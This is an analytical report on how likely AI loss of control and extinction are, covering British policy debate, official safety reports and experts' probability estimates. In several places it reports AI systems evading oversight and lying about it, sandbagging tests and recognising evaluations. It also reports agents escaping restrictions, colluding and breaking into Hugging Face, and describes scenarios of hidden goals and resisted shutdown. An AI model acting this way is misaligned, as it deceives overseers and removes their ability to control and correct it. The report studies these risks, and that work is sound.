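ControlAI began contacting MPs and peers in December 2024. By May 2026 it reported that 125 of them had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside evaluation. That is fewer than one in ten MPs and peers, but the signatories come from several parties and include former ministers. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". That claim is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so a person could sign the statement and still think superintelligence very unlikely this century.

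Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formal recognition of this threat, safeguards, and investment in British AI. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, makes the security argument more fully in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, but a superintelligent system would be a threat in its own right because it could improve and copy itself and resist shutdown. He recalls that before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and found it extraordinarily small. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Its absence is a good reason for caution, but doesn't show that the probability is high.

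In January 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. That was true only of the survey's question about failing to control AI. The same peer said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Another peer thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission.

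In September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The signatories, who included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

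Lord Wood of Anfield gave a longer answer for the government on 28 September, when a peer asked about international regulation of superintelligence. He acknowledged that AI's rapidly advancing capabilities bring "serious risks" and described Britain's work with other countries. He said existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems in Britain at the point of use. He did not say whether superintelligence was a security threat.

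Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a medical tool or a hiring program, because the harm depends on how people use it. It is a weaker answer to the campaign, because all the incidents Narayan described that month happened while developers or the AISI were building or testing systems, before any customer had used them. But a British ban would not stop the leading developers, who are mostly American and Chinese. Sobel admits in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill might not bring about an international agreement on its own.

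## Official scientific reports that give no probability

An international review, the AISI's tests, a parliamentary briefing and a set of government scenarios all cover loss of control, but none gives a probability for it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific review of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise him. Staff from AISI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat. The writers have full discretion over the content, make no policy recommendations and don't speak for the governments that support the work.

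The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, came out in May 2024. It called the overall likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". It accepted expert opinion as a guide because so little research was available, but said that such opinion "cannot replace research". It also noted that some researchers saw little progress towards the kind of system others feared, and that even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic.

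The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), the first full edition, said that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". For the risk to materialise, AI systems would need much greater abilities than they had, and they would have to use those abilities in ways that undermined human control, whether by design or by accident. The report said researchers had seen "modest advancement" towards such abilities since the interim report.

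In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that AI was improving too quickly for a yearly report. They therefore published the International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), one of two updates between the full editions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) again says that expert opinion varies greatly. It describes loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so bad. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

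The wording on likelihood had barely changed in 21 months, despite much new evidence on abilities. In laboratory experiments, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then lied about it. Other models did worse than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also regularly recognised when they were being tested. Outside these experiments, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

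Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. If a system switches off its oversight after someone tells it to succeed at all costs, that shows it can do so, but the instruction partly explains why it did. Bengio and colleagues also found that agents still lost track of longer tasks, and that no model could reliably complete the steps needed to keep itself running against people's wishes. They concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

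The report's chapter on loss of control covers only AI systems that actively undermine control. A separate chapter, on human autonomy, covers the gradual handover of decisions. It is mostly about individuals, such as doctors who became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI, and contains little about the gradual disempowerment of a whole society.

Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI's abilities but give no forecast for loss of control, so the lack of a probability isn't due to a general dislike of forecasts.

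### Ability and disposition

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers both whether AI models can get around the measures people use to control them and whether they are inclined to try. These questions are separate because a model might be able to copy itself to another computer but never do so.

The institute's researchers measure an ability by breaking it down into smaller ones and testing each in mock websites and networks that they build. They test leading models before and after release. Their self-replication test has 50 tasks. Bengio and colleagues include the 2025 results for two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at the other stages. Both models are now several generations old.

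The institute reviewed its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, it found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving".

One of those abilities is working for a long time without help. The Government Office for Science cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete in about half of their attempts. In March 2024 these tasks took a person about 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they took 12 hours. The length therefore doubled roughly every three months, compared with the average since 2019 of every seven months, which Bengio and colleagues cite. Software is a favourable case because a program is easy to check, and the office warns that the measurements don't show equal independence in other kinds of work.

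A model's results on separate tasks are hard to turn into a probability that it could complete the whole process. If a model needed ten steps to copy itself and succeeded at each one 90% of the time, it would complete all ten on only about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). But if the model can try again after a failure, or if thousands of people are running it at once, one success may be enough.

A model's disposition is harder to test than its ability. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but a model may behave well in a test either because it is well disposed or because it has detected the test. As models get better at telling tests from real use, their good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of their disposition.

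Better tests of AI abilities haven't produced a probability, partly because sufficient ability is only one of three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues now list. AI systems would also need a disposition to use their abilities harmfully and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Suppose the abilities are certain to arrive this century, and that a system disposed to use them harmfully would get the opportunity half the time. The overall risk is then 25% if the chance of such a disposition is 50%, but only 0.05% if that chance is 0.1%. More precise measurements of ability would not narrow that gap.

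### An assessment from the United Nations

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 gave scientists evidence about all three conditions that didn't come from an experiment on misbehaviour. The UN General Assembly's own panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made the incident the subject of its first brief. The panel, which has Bengio as a co-chair, announced its findings that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

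Seven months earlier, he and his colleagues had written that current systems lacked the abilities for loss of control. The two statements are compatible because they use different thresholds for that term. The UN panel's definition covers any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The international report uses the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop the OpenAI agents. Each condition is also a matter of degree, since a system needs far less skill to break into one company than to resist everyone trying to switch it off.

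The panel's default explanation is that people overlooked basic security practices, which is close to Yann LeCun's view of the incident. But the panel is more worried that today's training may give agents their own goals, and that they may deliberately break safety rules and cover it up. If so, a better sandbox would have prevented this break-in but would not have changed the disposition that led to it.

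The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It added, reasonably, that its uncertainty was no evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. Like the international report, it gave no probability.

### The briefing for the House of Lords

In his annual speech on threats in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. British peers debated the subject in January 2026, following his warning.

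The House of Lords Library, which prepares impartial briefings for peers, said in its briefing for the debate that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk. It described both the likelihood of loss of control and the harm it might do as "uncertain". It also quoted Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who had said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

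These documents largely agree, but they are not independent. Ten of the 18 notes to the Library's account of the danger cite the January 2025 edition of the international report, and three cite the Government Office for Science's 2023 paper. AISI staff work on the international report's secretariat and also helped to write the government's new scenarios. The same cautious wording in several official papers may therefore come from a single judgement.

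### The government's scenarios of June 2026

The Government Office for Science worked with the AISI and the science department on those scenarios, and published them on 15 June 2026 to replace the set it had prepared for the Bletchley summit. Like the earlier set, they describe five versions of the world in 2030. The office states that estimating the likelihood of each was outside its scope.

The office's original scenarios are not forecasts, because the method for choosing them did not require anyone to judge which future was most likely. Officials picked five important uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative.

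For the new set, officials split job losses and AI adoption into separate uncertainties, making six in total, and rewrote all the scenarios. They added a more hopeful scenario to better balance risks and opportunities, which is again a reason unrelated to probability.

Scenarios are meant to help officials check whether a policy would still work in a given future, not to forecast how likely that future is. An emergency plan that fails in one of the scenarios has a weakness, whether the chance of that scenario is 1% or 40%. Detail makes a scenario more useful for this but less likely to come true exactly as written, because each added detail is another thing that has to happen. The office expects the real future to combine parts of several scenarios.

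The table gives the office's scores for two of the six uncertainties. A higher capability score means more powerful AI, and a higher security score means people have better control of it and suffer less from its misuse.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Human control in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting documents, but do little damage. |
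| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Rogue systems have occasionally gathered resources, evaded shutdown and caused service outages. |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems mostly act as intended, because earlier incidents led to better safety work. |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems mostly act as intended, but people overrule them less and less. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system has hidden goals, deceives its operators and controls critical systems. |

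AI systems escape human control in two of the five scenarios. One of these, Open Frontier, has the lowest score for capability. Its AI is considerably stronger than AI in 2026 but still worse than skilled people at strategy and open-ended work. Loss of control in this scenario comes from powerful models that anyone can download and alter, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

Augmented Growth and Take-Off also differ in how people respond to warnings, which Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead to technical progress and international standards, much as Carlsmith hoped. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system has tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its developers are in an arms race and their fixes appear to work, so they dismiss the concern. The office doesn't say which response it expects.

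None of the scenarios includes human extinction by 2030. The office considers an existential threat only as the most extreme case in its outlook for the Take-Off scenario in the 2030s. It is more definite about disempowerment, writing that if the Transformation Economy scenario continued towards 2040, people would "likely become increasingly disempowered" as they delegated more important decisions, even if the AI systems remained secure.

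Among its general findings, the office writes that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". In 2023 it had added that many experts considered such an outcome highly unlikely. The new finding omits that qualification, which suggests that the office's advisers had become more concerned, though the word "could" doesn't indicate how much more.

### The case for leaving out a number

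The experts behind the international report would find it hard to agree on a single figure. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction; Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy; and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. The experts might have agreed on a very wide range. A single figure would have hidden their disagreement, and newspapers would probably have repeated it without the caveats.

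Researchers also lack detailed models of how the danger might arise and estimates of the uncertainty, according to Bengio and colleagues. Any probability would therefore rest largely on opinion, and ministers might give it more weight than it deserved because it came from an official scientific body.

Some preparations are sensible whether the probability is 0.5% or 10%. RAND's 2025 report for the government recommended a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, clear procedures for raising the alarm and measures to contain it.

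The Government Office for Science argues, more fundamentally, that uncertainty is different from risk and "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This goes too far, because evidence can reduce the uncertainty about AI in 2030 even though it cannot remove it. For example, a year of slow progress would make the Take-Off scenario less likely. The office itself relies on this when it tells officials to work out what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching.

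### What ministers have to guess

According to Bengio and colleagues, governments commissioned the international report so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". The report contains a great deal about severity but very little about likelihood. A danger with an "uncertain likelihood" might have a chance of one in a million or one in three, and a sensible government would respond differently to each.

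Officials who receive no probability tend to supply their own. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and dropped the two of the five scenarios in which AI progress slows. That may have been a good choice for testing a health service under pressure, but planners set those scenarios aside when no one had published a view on how likely they were.

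Even a wide range would help with some decisions. Suppose a minister is considering an emergency plan that is justified if the chance of a severe loss of control in the next ten years is above 0.01%. She is also considering a ban on AI agents in the power grid, which is justified only if that chance is above 2%. If her advisers say that the danger "cannot be ruled out", she can't decide on either measure. They could avoid false precision and still help her by saying that the chance is probably between 0.1% and 10%. She should then approve the plan, and she would know that she needs a narrower range to decide on the ban.

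Officials already judge the likelihood of earlier steps in the argument. The Government Office for Science writes that AI will "likely" reach human-level ability, particularly in high-risk fields such as hacking, before anyone has robust solutions to misalignment. It could add a date and a confidence rating to this forecast, as intelligence analysts do, and make similar forecasts about other steps, such as whether an AI system will evade shutdown for a week by 2030. The answers would be known within a few years and would show how far to trust the same advisers on longer-range questions.

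Repeating the questions would also be useful. The International AI Safety Report described expert opinion in the same words in January 2025 and February 2026, so readers can't tell whether the experts became more worried in between. If the secretariat asked the same experts for an anonymous estimate each year, with a fixed definition and date, a rise in the median from 1% to 3% would show ministers that opinion had shifted, even if neither figure was accurate.

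## Warnings and estimates from people who build or test AI

Many people who build or test advanced AI are less guarded than the official reports, but their best-known joint warning also gives no probability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as Klainerman (2026) recalls in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025) calls the three most cited living scientists in AI.

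People with very different estimates of the risk could sign this statement. Toby Ord, for example, put the risk at 10% but thought it would be a global priority even at 1%. The statement also mentions only extinction, so it doesn't show what the signatories thought about disempowerment.

### Hinton, Bengio and Amodei

Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was "more than 50%". They also quote him saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In September 2026, he told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance of extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

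These figures don't necessarily conflict. An "existential threat" can include disempowerment, and Hinton put no date on the higher figure. A person may also get a high number from their own reasoning and a lower one after allowing for colleagues who disagree. But a newspaper could accurately quote Hinton as giving humanity either worse than even odds or a nine in ten chance.

Bengio warns of losing control of AI in his essay *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, but gives no probability. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog on a road with steep drops on both sides that perhaps nobody has driven before. He considers the danger serious and its size unknown, which is also the position of the international reports he chairs.

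Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25% but gave no date. *On AI Doom* reports that he calls himself an optimist because he puts the chance of a "really, really bad outcome" at only 25%. It also reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, puts the chance of human extinction at 20%.

Amodei's most specific warning, written in September 2026, was that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. The warning includes no probability. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes the scenario as persistent botnets, or networks of hijacked computers. That would be a very serious loss of control, but people could survive it and perhaps reverse it.

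### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more pessimistic than any of them. His estimate is above 99%, according to Shariatmadari's (2025) review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. The "it" in the title is a sufficiently powerful AI system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft, writes in his post on the book that Yudkowsky warns such a system might kill everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with".

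Yudkowsky and Soares also helped write *The Problem*, which makes MIRI's case separately from the book. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Someone could agree and still think extinction unlikely if they expect that better methods will come first or that nobody will build superintelligence.

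The case starts from the claim that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, where AI took about a year to go from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest. Since they wrote, AI has made similar progress in mathematics. Results in both fields are easy to check, so the examples are good evidence that progress does not stop at human level where AI can practise easily, but weaker evidence about politics or military strategy.

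Next, Bensinger and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals. Timothy Gowers used to reject this claim. In a conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI system would need wants before it could want to kill anyone, and that it wasn't clear AI had any. He now says his arguments from that time were the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known answers.

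One such answer is that the word "want" doesn't matter. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it picks moves that lead to a win, and an opponent who ignores this will lose. To finish a month-long project for a company, an AI agent has to keep working towards a result and get around obstacles. Companies want agents that can do this, so this step in the argument is fairly strong. But it doesn't imply that a system will pursue one goal above everything else, which the rest of the argument depends on.

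Bensinger and colleagues then argue that the goals would very likely be wrong, a more confident version of the older argument that training can produce unintended goals. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith gave a similar premise a probability of only 40%. They disagree largely about how well developers can correct bad behaviour before a system becomes too powerful to correct, and experience with weaker systems can't fully settle that.

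The last step in the argument for catastrophe is that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Kaveh (2026), a physicist, thinks pessimists argue for this step least. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, he complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only a few vague paragraphs on the killing. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but he shares other sceptics' doubts about how quickly it could build a machine civilisation, and thinks nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack unnoticed. Some pessimists have tried to fill this gap. Gowers mentions a paper in which Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman classify the ways AI might kill everyone and give an example of each.

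Kaveh's objection is strongest against predictions of extinction by 2030. It is less persuasive over fifty years, because by then people may have built the factories and robots themselves and put AI systems in charge of them.

An estimate above 99% requires being extremely sure of all four of these steps. If each has a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the combined probability is 81%. To reach 99%, each would need about 99.75%, and the evidence doesn't seem good enough for that, particularly on the last two steps. A probability of 81% would still be alarming. Someone who gave each step 70% would get 24%.

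Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is avoidable. *The Problem* ends by arguing that governments can avert it with a sufficiently aggressive policy response. Yudkowsky's 99% therefore makes most sense as an estimate of the risk if AI development continues, though people often quote it without that condition.

Gowers read the book within a day and thought it better than he had expected. His post repeats many of its arguments, but he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He had long been more anxious about climate change, and had avoided the subject of AI risk partly because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities. His change of mind shows that the case can withstand some scrutiny from a capable newcomer, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's estimate, which Gowers does not adopt.

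### The break-in at Hugging Face

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year after the book came out. It reports that AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI did not disclose what had happened until the end of July, and then only in part. In a similar incident involving Anthropic that month, agents manipulated people instead of breaking into computers.

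METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain computing resources, pressured one another, and chose leaders.

Language models learn from human writing, so a group of them may produce messages about leaders and loyalty without having anything like human ambitions. The break-in is harder to dismiss, because it was a real attack on another company's computers. It supports the claim that agents can pursue a goal together by means their developers never chose. But people stopped these agents, so the break-in provides much less evidence about what would happen if nobody could.

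### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on the initial training of models at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Franzen). He also said that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Chen, 2026, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*). His posts received more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman.

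Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and said he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Chen reports that he also said Anthropic had "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger's job puts him in a good position to know whether such a plan exists, so in that respect this statement is more informative than his percentage.

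People soon conflated the two men's statements. Coxon gave no probability with his date, the end of the decade, and Hubinger's probability covered the ten years to 2036. Chen's headline attributes a 10% chance by 2030 to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his estimate as more than 10% "by 2030". If the risk were constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030.

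Hinton commented to the BBC within about two days, in response to the same controversy. Semafor also reported a warning from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and said most people could die. He announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit arm to help reduce the danger. Amodei then published his essay calling for companies and countries to control the pace of development. Ronacher notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Musk both said they wanted this too.

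Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president on 16 September to say that the speed of AI development was very worrying. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) presents the letter as an answer to people who suspect that such warnings are industry hype. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

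### Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the AISI, published an essay in TIME on 3 October. TIME's earlier profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, reports that he considered alignment solvable but progress on it slow, and thought commercial pressure made it hard for companies to put safety first. On this view, the danger is that developers will build extremely powerful systems before anyone has solved alignment.

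Irving lists four skills that a superintelligent system would need to kill everyone, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay. It would need to hack so that it could take over computers and move between them, persuade people to act for it, conceal its thoughts, and plan and coordinate many agents. Irving says that the newest models increasingly conceal their thoughts, and that all four skills are close to ones that companies deliberately train for.

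This is a good argument that the relevant abilities are coming, since an assistant that writes software and manages projects needs many of the same skills. It is a less complete account of how everyone would die. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND thought an AI system would also have to control the necessary physical systems and keep itself running after society collapsed. Hacking and persuasion might give it that control, because it could trick or pay people to do physical work. But Irving's list includes no way for the machines to get electricity and spare parts once the people were gone.

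Irving says that AI's capabilities, its motivations and human actions all affect humanity's chance of survival. He calls the odds "comparable to a coin flip", but says this estimate is imprecise because the main disputes about these factors are unresolved.

Uncertainty about several disputes doesn't automatically lead to 50%, though. Suppose everyone dies only if AI is capable enough, has bad motives and meets a poor human response. If each of these had an even chance given the others, the result would be 12.5%. To get 50%, each would need a chance of about 79% on average. If the capabilities were certain, the other two would each need about 71% on average. Irving's 50% therefore probably reflects more than uncertainty, and Irving seems to think that several of the disputes are more likely than not to turn out badly.

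He also predicts that researchers will not settle these disputes until it is too late to change course. Cotra (2026), who studies risks from AI, gives some historical support for this in *Science and speculation*. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached even a rough consensus. Cotra argues that science is slow because it requires evidence strong enough to convince people who start with very different opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's study also suggests that these disputes are hard to settle, because even the answer to one of its best questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap between sceptics and worried experts.

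If Irving is right about this, his estimate will not become much more reliable before governments have to act on it. His call to pause AI development doesn't depend on the exact figure. Someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 10% could support a pause for the same reason, if she thought it would work.

The next day, Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, reported another departure, that of David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its products. Robinson said he had left because the company's "culture is broken". His criticism concerns how OpenAI handles risk and doesn't imply any particular probability of extinction.

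### Estimates for the next year

In November the AI Futures Project forecast that, on the current path, AI would match the researchers at leading AI companies some time in 2027. In response, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would stop people from living normally within a year, as Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* His estimate included cases where people are "dead or enslaved", but also collateral damage from events such as major wars, so it would count people who survived a war that AI had started.

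Christiano gave a higher figure for a different event. He said at the Hinton Lectures that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover", according to Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. He gave no date. Wilkins also attributes the 20% warning to Christiano, but Wennerberg had quoted a longer version of it from Shlegeris five days earlier, so the words are probably Shlegeris's.

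Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This could be true even if the chance were below 50%. For example, someone with a 30% chance of dying from an AI accident, 25% from cancer and 20% from heart disease would probably die of something other than AI, even though AI was the most likely single cause.

| Person and date | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
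|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "Existential threat" | No period given |
| Hinton, by August 2025 | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Above 99% | Everyone dies | The book's claim applies if anyone builds superintelligence |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | No period given |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
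| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | Actions over the next two to ten years decide the outcome |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | "Maybe 20%" | Death, enslavement or serious disruption | Within one year |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast and easily as they can |

Irving and Christiano both gave 50/50 odds, but Christiano's estimate is for takeover if people follow the most reckless path, while Irving's is for death and seems to allow for the chance that people act sensibly. Irving is therefore considerably more pessimistic than Christiano, even though their figures match.

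### Polls of safety specialists

Famous individuals may not be typical of the people who work on AI safety. Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people in the field in 2021 and received 44 replies. He asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for a shortage of technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer for the second cause was about 40%.

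Answers varied widely by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. The outcome they were asked about was broader than extinction or disempowerment, because humanity could survive and keep control but still waste most of its potential.

Another survey from about the same time received 75 replies from a wider range of organisations. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. These estimates are surprisingly low, given that the survey also counted the misuse of AI, which should have raised them. One possible reason is that a much smaller proportion of the respondents were MIRI staff. The format may also have mattered, because respondents picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made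 low answers seem more normal.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

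The summit question did not mention AI. Most attendees probably had it in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw disempowerment as most of the danger, though they thought it might not make the future bad. The attendees were also keener to put more resources into preventing people from seizing power with AI than into preventing a takeover by misaligned systems, so some may have counted a permanent human dictatorship as disempowerment.

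In a discussion of the results, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt that such a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction, even if the extinction comes long afterward.

The summit's median is five times the 5% median among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But people who think the danger is small have little reason to attend a summit about preventing it. Critics also pointed out that the organisers had invited many people with a similar outlook and left some schools of thought poorly represented.

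Self-selection alone could produce a high median estimate among AI safety specialists. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers put the danger above 20%, and that these 100 are ten times as likely as the rest to specialise in safety. If all 100 specialise, so will 90 of the other 900. More than half of the specialists will then put the danger above 20%, even if specialising changes nobody's estimate. The real figures are unknown.

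### Inside knowledge and motives

People inside AI companies know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI's agents had been escaping their restrictions for about two months before the public heard about it. Staff also see unreleased models and know how much time their company gives to safety work. Their warnings on those subjects deserve more weight than comments from people who know only the released models.

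The advantage is smaller for an estimate of extinction, which also depends on disease, logistics and how governments respond. Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people hear 10% from Anthropic's alignment lead and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Harford (2026), an economist and journalist, suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that people are making up a number. Gold and Harford are right that Hubinger's job doesn't make his percentage a measurement, but people can learn from it how worried he is, which they can't learn from a statement like "AI could kill all humans".

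The science writer Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Forecasting records don't entirely support him. AI experts have recently underestimated progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public. That is a reason to listen to insiders about how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

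Insiders' estimates are also less independent than they may look. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, and Amodei now runs the company where Hubinger works. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute employed Bensinger and some of the people he surveyed. Hinton gave his 10% in September when commenting on an estimate already in the news. Such people read the same arguments and often discuss them with one another. If a shared assumption is wrong, for instance that a very intelligent system can overcome almost any physical obstacle, many of their estimates will be too high.

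Some critics suspect a commercial motive for these warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. But companies also have reasons to play the danger down. An employee who says the company's products may kill everyone invites regulation and lawsuits, and may reduce the value of her shares. Coxon and Robinson had left their employers, and Irving had left the AISI, so a wish to promote their former employers' products doesn't explain their statements well.

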